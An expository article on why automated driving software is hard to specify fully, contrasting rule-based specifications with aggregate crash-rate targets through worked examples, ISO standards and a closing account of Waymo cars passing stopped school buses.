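# Performance metrics in place of full specifications for automated driving software

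## Driving software and what a specification does for it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without human supervision while the system is on. Its software, the driving stack, turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers in older branches of automotive software usually start from a specification, a statement of permitted behaviour precise enough to judge a single case as right or wrong. Nobody has written one for the whole of driving, so developers, researchers and regulators judge driving stacks largely by results measured over many drives, such as injury crashes per million miles, the smoothness of the ride, or the share of trips completed. How far these measurements can replace a specification depends on what a specification does, which is easiest to see in the parts of a car that already have one.

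### One left turn through the stack

The driving task has an agreed definition. The safety standard ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) lists its functions as steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. A typical driving software stack divides this work among perception, prediction, planning and control.

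A car is waiting at a green light to turn left, in a country that drives on the right, while traffic comes the other way. Perception converts the output of cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of nearby objects and people: a van 70 metres off and closing at 50 km/h, a cyclist behind it, and a pedestrian near the crossing where the turn will end. Prediction estimates what each is likely to do. The van will probably go straight on, though it might slow to turn, and the pedestrian may step out. The planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, compares options such as waiting, creeping forward or going now, and discards those that would bring the car too close to the others in any of their likely futures. Control then works out the steering angle and the pressure on the brake or accelerator that will keep the car on the chosen path. The cycle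 repeats many times a second, so the plan can still change if the van speeds up.

In a modular stack, each module passes human-readable output to the next. If the car pulls out in front of the van, an engineer can replay the log and see whether perception misjudged the van's speed or the planner accepted too small a gap. The alternative is a single network trained end to end to turn sensor data into a path or driving commands, with no hand-designed list of objects in between. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) gives Tesla's camera-based system as the example. Its developers correct it mainly through data. A network runs silently in customers' cars, more than 200 automatic triggers pick out moments when its estimates look wrong, and those moments go into the next round of training. This design avoids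 losing information between modules, but it also removes the interfaces where an engineer could have specified what each module must provide to the next. Many real stacks fall between these two designs.

### Requirement, specification and assumption

Michael Jackson, a British software engineer, and the computer scientist Pamela Zave worked out the standard account of what such a written statement is. By Zave's own description of their work, requirements concern the environment and nothing else. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, distinguishes three kinds of statement. A requirement R is a condition in the world that the customer wants the machine to bring about. An assumption about the world, E, is a condition that holds whatever the machine does. A specification S is a condition at the boundary between the two, on the signals the machine can read and the commands it can issue.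 The specification is adequate when

E, S ⊢ R

that is, when R follows from E and S by deduction, with no further knowledge of the world. Jackson is strict about what may count as S. It must come down to instructions of two forms: when condition c holds, make event e happen within time t; or, when c holds, do not let e happen. The software must be able to work out c from the signals it has received, and e must be under its control.

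Suppose that in the left turn, the car takes 4 seconds to cross the oncoming lane and the developer wants 2 seconds to spare. The requirement is that no oncoming vehicle arrives while the car is in its lane. The specification might forbid the car from beginning the turn while perception reports an oncoming vehicle within 85 metres. The assumptions are that perception reports every such vehicle at its true distance and that none travels faster than 50 km/h, at which 85 metres takes about 6 seconds. If both hold, the rule meets the requirement. But a van doing 80 km/h covers the distance in 3.8 seconds and reaches the junction with the car still in its path, even though the code is correct. A better rule would use the van's measured speed, but would rest on another assumption, such as that the van does not accelerate.

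Real systems fail in the same way. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator and wants to set off. Air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so on a hot day the software can meet its specification and still release the brake when the driver doesn't want to move. The paper also describes a more serious case, an Airbus A320 that landed in the rain at Warsaw. Its braking logic may have relied on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving along the runway, which is false when the tyres ride on a film of water.

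### From hazard to test

Carmakers have an established procedure for turning what they want to happen in the world into tested code. It is set out in ISO 26262, the main automotive standard for functional safety, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the steps. Engineers identify hazards, such as following another vehicle too closely, and assess the risk of each. For each hazard they set a safety goal, a top-level requirement meant to mitigate it. They refine the goal into functional requirements, then technical ones, and finally hardware and software requirements. Each goal has a grade from A to D (the highest risk), and every requirement derived from the goal inherits that grade, which determines how rigorous the work on the requirement must be.

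Engineers draw the software part of this process as a V. They write requirements, architecture and detailed design down the left arm, checking each level against the one above, and write the code at the bottom. The right arm is testing, first of single units, then of assembled components, then of the complete software, each against the matching level on the left. The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case lets an assessor trace a piece of code back to the hazard it was written to address.

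The left arm presupposes a complete specification of the safety requirements. Salay and Czarnecki made a rough estimate of how many of the standard's verification and testing methods would still apply without one, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. About half of each kind would no longer apply, even if engineers could read and understand the implementation. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the implementation, as with most neural networks, three quarters of the verification methods no longer apply, while 97% of the testing methods still do. These figures depend on the two researchers' judgement of which methods apply, but the difference makes sense because testers need to know what the software should have done and don't need to look inside it.

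ISO 26262 also starts from the premise that the intended function is safe, and guards only against departures from that function. A car can cause harm with nothing broken, and ISO published ISO 21448, "safety of the intended functionality", to cover that case. The standard attributes such harm to a weakness that has no effect until some circumstance, called a triggering condition, activates it. The weakness may be technical, as in ISO's example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on the motorway. It may also be in the specification, as when the specification omits an unusual road sign and the system cannot handle the sign properly. In these terms, the 85-metre rule above is an insufficient specification, and the speeding van is its triggering condition.

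The remedies in ISO 21448 include changing the function and restricting its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to drive. Developers must also evaluate the system in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. Because that search could continue indefinitely, they set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, such as at most one accident in a given number of kilometres. Such a criterion is already a different kind of statement from the specification it supplements.

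### What engineers use a specification for

A specification is most obviously useful in design. In Jackson's account, it links the work of programmers, who can use it without studying roads or drivers, to that of other engineers, who can reason about the road without reading code. It also helps with verification before the car is driven. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, while a training set covers only the examples in it, so an engineer can sometimes show that a design is correct for inputs nobody has tried. In testing, engineers need the specification to judge whether a car's recorded speed and position are correct.

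The other uses are commercial and legal as much as technical. A carmaker that buys a braking controller can write the specification into the contract, so that the supplier is responsible for S and the carmaker for E and for the deduction that leads to R. After an accident, investigators can use the same division to ask whether the component broke its specification, whether an assumption about the world was false, or whether the requirement never followed from the two. The handbrake that releases on a hot day is an example of a false assumption, which testing against the controller's specification would not reveal.

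### Adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed set by the driver and slows to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, is a small example of all of this. Its standard is ISO 15622 (ISO, 2018), and a fourth edition is in draft. The central quantity is the time gap τ = c/v, where c is the clearance to the vehicle ahead and v is the car's own speed. The shortest gap the driver can select must be at least 0.8 seconds, and above 8 m/s the system must offer at least one setting between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds. In steady following, the clearance must not fall below the larger of a fixed minimum distance and the shortest selectable gap multiplied by the speed. A system that works down to standstill must switch to holding the car in place within 3 seconds after it stops behind another vehicle.

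The standard also limits braking. *Stress Testing Method for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Nalic, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the limits from an earlier standard, which ISO merged into this one with minor changes. In that earlier standard, average deceleration must not exceed 3.5 m/s² above 20 m/s or 5 m/s² below 5 m/s. Developers add their own requirements. *Test Case Generation for Drivability Requirements of an Automotive Cruise Controller* (2023) describes one for an industrial cruise controller: the car must be within 3 km/h of a newly set speed after 30 seconds and stay there.

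With numbers like these, a single moment of driving can pass or fail. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the 0.8-second minimum is 24 metres, so a car that settles at 20 metres violates the specification, whatever its record over the previous million miles.

The numbers are also precise enough for a machine to use. In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) gave a small language model a cruise-control specification drawn partly from ISO 15622 and let it rewrite its code until the result passed a series of automatic checks, which took an average of 16.3 attempts over three runs. In a driving simulator, behind a lead car with randomised behaviour, all three programs kept a distance of roughly 10 metres and stayed within the acceleration limit of 5 m/s². But the researchers chose the 10 metres themselves, and that distance respects a 0.8-second gap only up to 12.5 m/s, or 45 km/h. The programs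 met the specification, but the specification was flawed, as anyone with the standard can discover with one division. It is hard to imagine finding the flaw so easily in a system with no written target distance.

Cruise control is an easy case, though, largely because of what the standard leaves out. The system is meant for highways closed to pedestrians and non-motorised vehicles, and it need not react to stationary objects. The standard's limits also do not guarantee that the car stops in time. Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s, 24 metres apart, and the leader brakes at 8 m/s², which is within the range Nalic and colleagues give for drivers in an emergency. The leader stops in 56 metres, so the follower has 80 metres in which to stop. Braking at 3.5 m/s², it uses 71 of them just slowing to 20 m/s. *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control*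 (2021) reports a trial in which a tight deceleration limit likewise kept the car from braking in time, and the driver had to take over at 10 m/s with the gap already unsafe.

The specification is still adequate because it assumes an attentive driver. In Jackson's notation, the driver is part of E and handles the stalled lorry, the emergency stop and anything else S does not mention. An ADS has no such driver to fall back on. On a trip across a city, it must also handle pedestrians, cyclists, parked vans and left turns across traffic, which the cruise-control standard could leave out. What could a developer specify for that trip that would serve the same purpose as the time gap on the highway?

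## Why the whole driving task resists full specification

A developer might start specifying a trip across a city with "take the passenger to the station safely, lawfully and without undue delay". This is a requirement in Jackson's sense, because it concerns only the world outside the machine, and it is exact enough for a human driver. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of driving from York to London. People cope well with such open-ended goals because they fill in the details on the way. The developer of an ADS must either settle those details beforehand or build software that settles them on the road. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for the resulting difference between what people intend a system to do and what its written specification covers.

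The argument that nobody can fully specify the whole driving task has five premises: the road is an open context; perception depends on categories that have no complete definition; traffic law is too vague to serve as a specification; a training set cannot replace a specification; and roads, laws and software keep changing. Some are much stronger than others, and some show only that a full specification would be expensive.

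### The open road

Burton and colleagues use "open context" to mean an environment too complex at any one moment, and too changeable over time, to describe completely in advance. City streets hold road users of widely varying size, speed and ability, and people may behave differently once automated vehicles drive among them. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) consider a single intersection. An engineer can describe it by its lanes, signs, traffic lights and road users when testing a planner, but testing a camera system means adding the light, the weather, and the colour and texture of everything in view. At the level of pixels, the combinations are practically infinite. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that an ODD can only be a coarse description, and that nobody can determine every property of the world that matters.

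The number of possible situations does not by itself prevent a full specification, though, because a specification need not list them one by one. The rule that forbids the left turn while an oncoming vehicle is within 85 metres applies at every junction, in any weather, to vehicles of any colour. Similarly, a programmer can specify a sorting routine in one sentence, even though it must work on infinitely many lists. If the open-context argument were only that the road presents too many situations to list, it would also rule out specifying the sorting routine.

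The stronger argument is that people who write a rule cannot know which features of a situation will matter. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed its first system that lets the driver look away from the road, and gives potholes as an example. Engineers who follow ISO 26262 look for departures from the function as defined. If the definition doesn't say that the car should slow down for a bad surface, driving into a pothole at full speed is not a departure, so the engineers will never derive a safety requirement about it. In Jackson's notation, R may follow correctly from E and S even though E includes an unnoticed assumption that the road surface is sound.

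Developers who follow ISO 21448 search for such gaps, but Burton and McDermid (2023) argue in *Closing the gaps* that some unknown triggering conditions will inevitably remain in systems this complex. The hardest to predict are those that arise when several states of the environment and the system interact. So nobody can show that a specification of city driving is complete. This is a serious limit, but a specification can still be adequate without that proof. Engineers accept a similar limit when they design a bridge for loads that nobody has yet measured.

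### What counts as a pedestrian

Even a rule that covers the right situations has to use words such as "vehicle" and "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki, who credit the example to Spanfelner and colleagues, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. "A person on foot" is a start, but the car should also give way to someone in a wheelchair, someone pushing a bicycle and a worker climbing out of a manhole, and it should not stop for a person on a poster. An engineer can add each of these cases to the definition but will never finish the list. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that rules capture such categories only in part, and that people also need examples. In Jackson's scheme, the software must also be able to work out the conditions in S from the signals it receives, and no one knows how to define a wheelchair user in terms of pixel values.

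A panel of people can do part of the job of a written definition of a pedestrian. Almost any adult can tell whether a photograph shows one, and Salay and Czarnecki remark that all humans are experts on the subject. A panel can therefore judge single cases as right or wrong, which is most of what a tester wants from a specification. But it can judge only images that somebody has already recorded, so unlike a written rule, it can't support a claim about all the images a car might encounter.

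Another option is to tell the car to avoid every solid object, whatever it is. This works for a fallen branch, but the planner has to predict where moving objects will go, and that depends partly on their category. Abrecht and colleagues note that many data sets contain no electric scooters, so a detector trained on them would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian. In two seconds, a scooter rider at 20 km/h covers 11 metres, while a pedestrian at 5 km/h covers less than 3.

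Even if engineers agree on what counts as a pedestrian, they may still be unable to build a system that meets its specification every time. Werling and colleagues give a plausible requirement that the system must detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most 1 metre in the distance. This is precise enough to judge a single case, but no current perception system can meet it with certainty, and intensive testing will always turn up violations. ISO 26262 expects engineers to resolve every error they find, which they cannot do here.

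### Traffic law as a ready-made specification

The driving rules that legislators have already written are difficult to use as a software specification, as Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) explain in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*. Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code tells an overtaking driver to move back to the left "as soon as you can" but not to "cut in". The driver has to return quickly but also wait long enough, and the rule gives no distance for either. Other rules have exceptions or conflict in some contexts, and the drafters left human readers to resolve these cases.

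The Highway Code asks drivers not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. Whether a driver complies depends on what the other driver would have done if the first had waited, and no sensor can measure that. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that a developer specifying the right behaviour must therefore make assumptions about how other people will act, and that the safety of the whole system is in doubt if those assumptions fail.

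Even a zebra crossing raises such questions. In *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) ask what a car should do when a pedestrian is about to cross beside the marked area instead of on it. An adult will probably wait for the car to pass, but a child may step out, believing it has right of way. Passengers may want the car to stop only if it would otherwise hit someone, while pedestrians may want it to slow down early to show that it will let them cross. The traffic code does not specify which of these expectations the car should meet, so the developer has to choose.

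Yet police officers, driving examiners and judges apply these rules to single drives every day. The law is vague only in borderline cases, and driving instructors already teach a common reading of it. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that instructors spend much of their time on special cases, and that the licensing test largely checks whether learners interpret the rules in the same way. A developer could likewise adopt one cautious reading and express it in numbers. A draft European regulation shows what can happen when rules are made numerical.

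### Fixed numbers in a draft regulation

Elli and Weast (2021), in *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements*, examined a draft of the regulation that the European Commission adopted the following year. Some of the draft's requirements used undefined terms, such as "sufficient space" and "cautious". Others were exact, such as the requirement that a vehicle approaching from behind be at least 4 seconds from a collision at the end of a lane change. The time to collision is the gap between the vehicles divided by the difference in their speeds.

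If a car is stuck in a slow lane at 20 km/h and the next vehicle in the faster lane is doing 50 km/h, the speed difference is 8.3 m/s, so the car needs a gap of 33.3 metres to change lanes. In heavy traffic, it might wait a long time for one.

At high speed, the same rule requires too small a gap. If the follower is travelling at 25 m/s and the car at 24 m/s, a gap of 4 metres complies, although the follower will travel 25 metres during a one-second reaction if the car suddenly brakes. Elli and Weast add that the required gap falls to zero at equal speeds. A separate clause, which they quote, partly fixes this by requiring a follower at the same or a lower speed to be at least one second behind when the lane change starts. But the two clauses are poorly matched. At 25 m/s, the car must begin the lane change at least 25 metres ahead of a follower keeping pace with it, yet may end it 4 metres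 ahead of one that is catching up.

According to Elli and Weast, the draft also missed common dangerous cut-ins. It required the car to avoid a collision with a vehicle cutting in only if that vehicle had been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it was more than 30 centimetres into the lane. The duty also depended on the time to collision at that moment. Elli and Weast conclude that the draft would have harmed both the flow and the safety of traffic.

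Their evidence is arithmetic, without any trial or traffic simulation, but the arithmetic is easy to check and mostly holds up. Both worked for Intel, whose subsidiary Mobileye had developed the formulas they recommend, and the remedy they propose is a better rule. For a turn across oncoming traffic, they would replace the fixed 4 seconds with

t = v / (2b) + ρ

where v is the speed of the oncoming vehicle, b is its braking deceleration and ρ is its response time. With b = 6 m/s² and ρ = 1 second, this comes to 1.7 seconds for a vehicle at 30 km/h.

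In the left turn described earlier, the van was approaching at 50 km/h and the car needed 4 seconds to cross its lane. The developer's rule required 85 metres. The draft's 4 seconds, measured at the start of the turn, equals 56 metres, and the formula gives 2.2 seconds, or 30 metres. At 30 metres, the van's driver has just enough room to stop and will need nearly all of it, because the car will still be in the lane. Nobody gets hurt if the driver reacts within a second, but the turn clearly goes against the Highway Code's advice against making others slow down.

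All three rules are precise enough to judge a single turn, but they give different answers for any van between 30 and 85 metres away. They differ in how much braking and risk the turning car may impose on somebody else, and neither physics nor a better formula can settle how much is acceptable.

### Learning from examples

Perception is hard to specify, so developers train software on examples instead. Salay and Czarnecki deny that these examples can serve as the specification. A training set is incomplete, may not represent the road, and tends to contain few dangerous cases because those are rare. Success in training does not verify the model either, since training fits the model to those same examples. Burton and colleagues add that although the developer no longer has to write down the intended behaviour, they must still show that the learned behaviour matches it. They imagine a network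 that gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. One frame later, when a person would see no difference, the network gives a 26% probability that it is a pedestrian and 67% that it is a road sign.

In 2018 this was a serious problem for anyone who wanted to apply ISO 26262. The standard listed 83 software methods. Salay and Czarnecki's estimate that about half of those for verification and testing lapse without a specification rests on a weighted score. For each safety grade a, they calculated

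S(a) = Σ C(m) R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

where the sums run over all methods m of one type, either verification or testing. C(m) is 1 if the method still applies and 0 if it does not. R(m, a) is 1 for a method that the standard recommends at that grade and 2 for one that it highly recommends. With a readable implementation but no specification, the average over the four grades was 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing. The scores count recommendations, so they do not measure how much safety each method provides, and two methods that would catch the same faults count twice.

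ISO has since tried to fill the gap with ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to vehicle components that use AI. An annex covers the places where ISO 26262 does not fit machine learning. The document also gives developers a method for deriving safety requirements for a learned component. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers start from sources such as the component's functional requirements, a definition of its possible inputs, and weaknesses found in operation.

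*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how developers can derive requirements for a data set from those safety requirements and keep a traceable link between the two. The training set then has to meet a specification, although it is still not one itself. If the car must detect wheelchair users at dusk, for example, someone has to check that the data set contains enough examples of them.

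The ISO document does not restore the old procedure. Its introduction states that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible, because the uses of AI are so varied and the technology moves so fast. Each project must instead make its own argument that its AI components are safe. The document also assumes that developers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance requirements for each component, but Werling and colleagues write that existing standards do not explain how to do that for a system like BMW's. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

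A developer can specify that the car must stop for a red light whether programmers wrote the software or a network learned it. In Kirchner and Knoll's experiment, a language model wrote the cruise-control programs, and they were still tested against a fixed set of checks. Learning stops an assessor from tracing code back to a hazard, which is a real loss, but it does not by itself make the car's behaviour impossible to specify.

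### Roads, laws and software that change

A specification that was adequate last year may not be adequate now. Electric scooters appeared after engineers had assembled many of their data sets, sensors age, and legislators amend traffic codes. Retraining a network to fix one fault can also change its behaviour in cases it used to handle well.

Taken alone, change is the weakest of the five premises, because every specification needs maintenance. The cruise-control standard, for example, is on its way to a fourth edition. But changes in the law are published with a date, whereas developers get no notice when road users change their behavior, such as when teenagers start riding two to a scooter. ISO 21448 therefore requires developers to monitor vehicles in the field after release. Developers have to keep paying to update a specification, and they need data from the road to know when it has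 gone out of date.

### Narrowing the operational design domain

Developers can instead specify a smaller task. BMW's system works only in traffic jams on motorways, at up to 60 km/h. Burton and colleagues describe other systems limited to selected stretches of highway, in limited weather and without overtaking, or to parts of a city for which the developer has detailed maps. Such limits remove some situations from the task, since a system confined to motorways never has to turn left across traffic, but as Burton and colleagues point out, they also mean that the vehicle does less.

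Narrowing the ODD also leaves some of the problem in place. People sometimes walk on motorways, and Werling and colleagues use a pedestrian in the lane as their standard example of an event that nobody can predict. Their answer is statistical. In a simplified illustration, a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians, which leads to estimated miss rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

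p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or about 1 in 90,000. To reach the same estimate by testing the car as a whole, the engineers would need roughly 100,000 successful stops in a row. The saving depends on independence, which is doubtful in fog, for example, because fog can impair the camera and the lidar together. But the illustration shows what specification can still do here. Engineers can specify the voting rule exactly, while the requirement on each sensor becomes a probability.

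The operational design domain (ODD) also needs a description, and the industry has not agreed on how to write one. For *Setting AI in context* (2022), Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues interviewed 13 people, most of them at carmakers and their suppliers, and all 13 mentioned the lack of a standard format. One described deriving the ODD from the system's intended uses, and another described the reverse. The sample is small, and a common format may well emerge. A harder problem is that the car must recognise when it has left its ODD, and "heavy rain" or "dense traffic" is no easier to define for a camera than "pedestrian".

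### Translating the traffic code into logic

Some researchers have tried to make traffic law precise directly. Salem and colleagues cite several groups that translated parts of the German road traffic regulations into formal logic, including temporal logic, which has operators for ideas such as "always" and "within five seconds". In that style, the UK rule on overtaking might become

□ ( p → ◇≤T ( l ∧ g ≥ τv ) )

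In words, whenever the car has just passed another vehicle (p), it will be back in the left lane (l) within T seconds, with a gap g to the overtaken vehicle of at least τ seconds at that vehicle's speed v. A computer can check any recorded drive against this formula. But the Highway Code gives no value for T or τ, so the translator has to choose them. The formula also gives the wrong answer when a second lorry is 100 metres ahead and any sensible driver would stay out to pass both.

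Salem and colleagues make the same objection in general terms. They argue that legislators were vague on purpose, and that translating the law directly into a formula leaves the translator's assumptions untraceable. To record those assumptions, they propose a method that uses an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations that software can reason about. Developers first collect the legal, social and ethical expectations of the vehicle, including those that conflict. Then, for one scenario at a time, they settle on a consistent set of permitted manoeuvres and record the source and assumptions behind each.

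The researchers tried this method on only two scenarios under German law and found that it helped them identify weaknesses in the specification. They acknowledge that it may be hard to scale. They also observe that rulebooks, which rank rules by priority for cases where a car cannot obey them all, depend on similar choices about what matters most in each situation.

Language models could make much of this work easier. A model that can write a cruise controller from a standard can probably draft temporal-logic formulas for thousands of scenarios, and other software can check them for contradictions. That would weaken any argument that rests on the labour involved, but it would not settle the values of T and τ. A model can propose 1.5 seconds, just as Kirchner and Knoll picked their 10 metres, but someone with the authority to adopt the number still has to do so and take responsibility for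 it.

### Specifying the whole vehicle

In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientists Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry accept that it may not be possible to specify perception formally, and advise engineers to start with the whole system instead. An engineer may not be able to define a pedestrian in pixels, but can easily state that the car must keep a minimum distance from other objects, and then work out how well perception must perform to make that possible.

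*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes a system in which a learned pedestrian detector passes its results to a conventional braking controller. The safety requirements are explicit, and engineers can check whether the system meets them in a simulator while varying the weather and the pedestrian's appearance, distance and direction. They know what counts as a pedestrian in the simulator because a programmer put it there. After a collision on a real road, it is also usually clear whether the car hit a pedestrian.

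This is a good answer to the pedestrian problem, because it is much easier to judge whether the car hit someone than whether a network should have labelled a particular patch of pixels as a person. It helps less with the rest of the driving task. A car could keep its distance from everything by never leaving its parking space, so the specification must also require progress. On a crowded street, people walk within centimetres of a stationary car, so a fixed minimum distance needs exceptions. No developer can promise that the car will never be in a collision, because another driver may run into it. The promise must therefore include assumptions about how other people drive, which reintroduces the difficulties with traffic law.

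### Impossible, too costly or possible in part

"Driving cannot be specified" can therefore mean several things. Proving that a specification for an open road has left nothing out does look impossible, because the proof would need a complete list of the things that might matter, and neither more computing power nor more careful engineers can supply one. They also can't guarantee that perception will never miss a pedestrian, at least with any sensors now in use.

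Other parts of the job are merely laborious, such as working through thousands of scenarios, recording the assumptions and revising everything when the streets change. Arguments based on the work involved go out of date as tools improve, so a developer who relied on them in 2018 should reconsider them. A third group of obstacles is decisions that nobody has made. For example, a regulator could set 56 metres as the lawful gap for a left turn in front of a van doing 50 km/h. This would give developers a number to use, but it might also cause long queues at junctions.

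Developers can already specify much of the driving task. For speed limits, red lights, braking distances and the logic that combines three sensors, they can clearly judge whether the software met the requirement in a single case. However, they cannot use such rules to write a full account of acceptable driving that the car can also satisfy every time. For example, a developer who requires a car to detect pedestrians within 50 metres, and knows that it will occasionally fail, must also decide how many failures are acceptable in a given number of encounters.

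## How a target for aggregate performance differs from a specification

A limit on missed pedestrians per thousand encounters does not forbid any particular miss, whereas the 85-metre rule applies to every left turn the car makes. In practice, people call both specifications. Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that developers often specify machine-learning applications by measures of optimisation and efficiency rather than by requirements tied to what people need from the system. But the two kinds of statement differ in form, which affects what an engineer, a regulator or a court can do with each.

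### The two statements in symbols

Let D be the set of all possible drives, where a drive d is a full record of one trip, including what other road users did. A specification picks out a set A of allowed drives, and the software meets it when

d ∈ A for every drive d that the software can produce.

A single drive outside A shows that the software does not meet the specification.

An aggregate target concerns the drives taken together. The software and the mix of situations it encounters determine how probable each drive is. If h(d) is the number of injury crashes in a drive and ℓ(d) is its length in millions of miles, the target is

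λ = (mean of h) / (mean of ℓ) ≤ λ₀

where both means are over that probability distribution, and λ₀ is the acceptance criterion, such as 1 injury crash per million miles.

No single drive can breach a target for aggregate performance, such as a limit of one injury crash per million miles. A ten-mile trip that ends in an injury crash is compatible with that limit as long as no more than about one ten-mile trip in 100,000 ends that way. A trip in which the car runs a red light and hits nobody does not count toward the limit. A fleet can also miss the target without a single bad drive if other drivers run into its cars often enough. If the limit is 100 crashes in 100 million miles, the 101st crash puts the fleet over it, even though that crash may be no worse than the previous 100.

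The target works like a specification only when λ₀ = 0, because then any single drive with an injury crash violates it. No developer could meet a target of zero on a road with other drivers.

In Jackson's terms, an aggregate target is a numerical requirement. It concerns injuries on the road, outside the machine, and contains no instruction that a programmer could turn into code. The mix of situations is part of E, so a developer has to make assumptions about it before predicting λ.

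### Using the two in practice

| Use | Specification | Aggregate target |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on one drive | Allowed or forbidden | None |
| Dependence on exposure | The rule is the same wherever the car drives | The same software can pass in one city and fail in another |
| Division among modules | Engineers derive a requirement for each module | Many divisions are compatible with the same target |
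| Locating a fault | The broken rule or false assumption shows where to look | A high rate shows only that something is wrong |
| Testing before deployment | One failed test is enough to reject the software | Testers need many drives in a realistic mix |
| Freedom left to the designer | Any design that stays within the rules | Any design with a low enough rate |
| Assigning blame | The breach points to whoever was responsible for the rule or assumption | Somebody must supply a separate standard of conduct |

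Exposure means how much driving was done and how often each kind of situation arose in it. Suppose a car has 2 injury crashes per million miles in cities and 0.5 on motorways. If it drives half its miles in each, its overall rate is 1.25, and it misses a target of 1. If its operator moves it to a route that is 80% motorway, its rate falls to 0.8 and it meets the target with the same software.

Dividing the target among modules is a problem for anyone who buys software from a supplier. If perception misses a pedestrian, the chance of injury depends partly on how fast the planner was driving. A cautious planner with mediocre perception can therefore meet the same target for the whole car as a faster planner with excellent perception. The engineers can choose one combination and give each module its own limit, as Werling and colleagues did for their three sensors. But the perception supplier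 can't sensibly sign a contract for a crash rate that depends on somebody else's planner.

### Where the aggregate target is the better instrument

An aggregate target is defined by the outcome people want. Under the 85-metre rule, a car that turned in front of a van doing 80 km/h would have met its specification and still been hit. A crash rate includes that collision whether or not anyone had thought about speeding vans. It also includes crashes involving an unmentioned pothole or two teenagers on one scooter, so the people who set the target don't have to predict what will go wrong.

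A target for aggregate performance also leaves designers free to find better solutions. The three rules for the left turn required gaps of 30, 56 and 85 metres. With only a crash target to meet, a designer could use a longer gap on wet roads and a shorter one when the oncoming van is already slowing, without needing a rule change. A regulator can apply the same target to a modular stack and a single end-to-end network, even though they have no internal parts in common. Perception will sometimes fail, but a developer can still honestly meet a target that allows a stated number of failures.

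These advantages depend on the harm being common enough to show up in the total.

### Two fleets with the same crash rate

Two fleets of driverless cars could each have 100 injury crashes in 100 million miles. In the first fleet, the errors, such as misjudged gaps and late braking, have no pattern that anyone can find. The second fleet illegally passes all 10,000 stopped school buses it meets and hits a child on 5 of those occasions. Its other 95 crashes happen in scattered circumstances. The metric is the same for both fleets, exactly 1 injury crash per million miles, and the second fleet's other 9,995 illegal passes do not affect it.

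The same number of crashes has injured people in each fleet, so the metric might be right if only the total amount of harm matters. Even then, the operators ought to do different things next, because the second could prevent five crashes by correcting one behaviour, while the first has no such easy improvement to make.

The equality also depends on exposure. If both fleets move to a district with ten times as many stopped school buses, and nothing else changes, the bus-passing fleet will have about 50 crashes at buses and 145 in all, while the scattered fleet will stay near 100. The operator could not have predicted this difference from the original figure.

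It also matters who bears the risk. Parents who accept that any car may occasionally make a mistake have not agreed to a car that will certainly drive past their child's bus every morning. After the first few buses, the second operator also knows that its car will keep doing this, and a court would probably treat a known and repeated violation differently from an unforeseen error.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

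When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, says passing the bus while the arm is out is illegal in all 50 states. In a statement included in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, NHTSA also said that other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023.

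On 22 September 2025, a driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped for a school bus in Atlanta and then drove around it, near children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about 2 million a week. That much mileage makes a crash rate more reliable, but it also led the investigators to conclude that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

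The school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on all 519 of its buses. The cameras recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November, the period given in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

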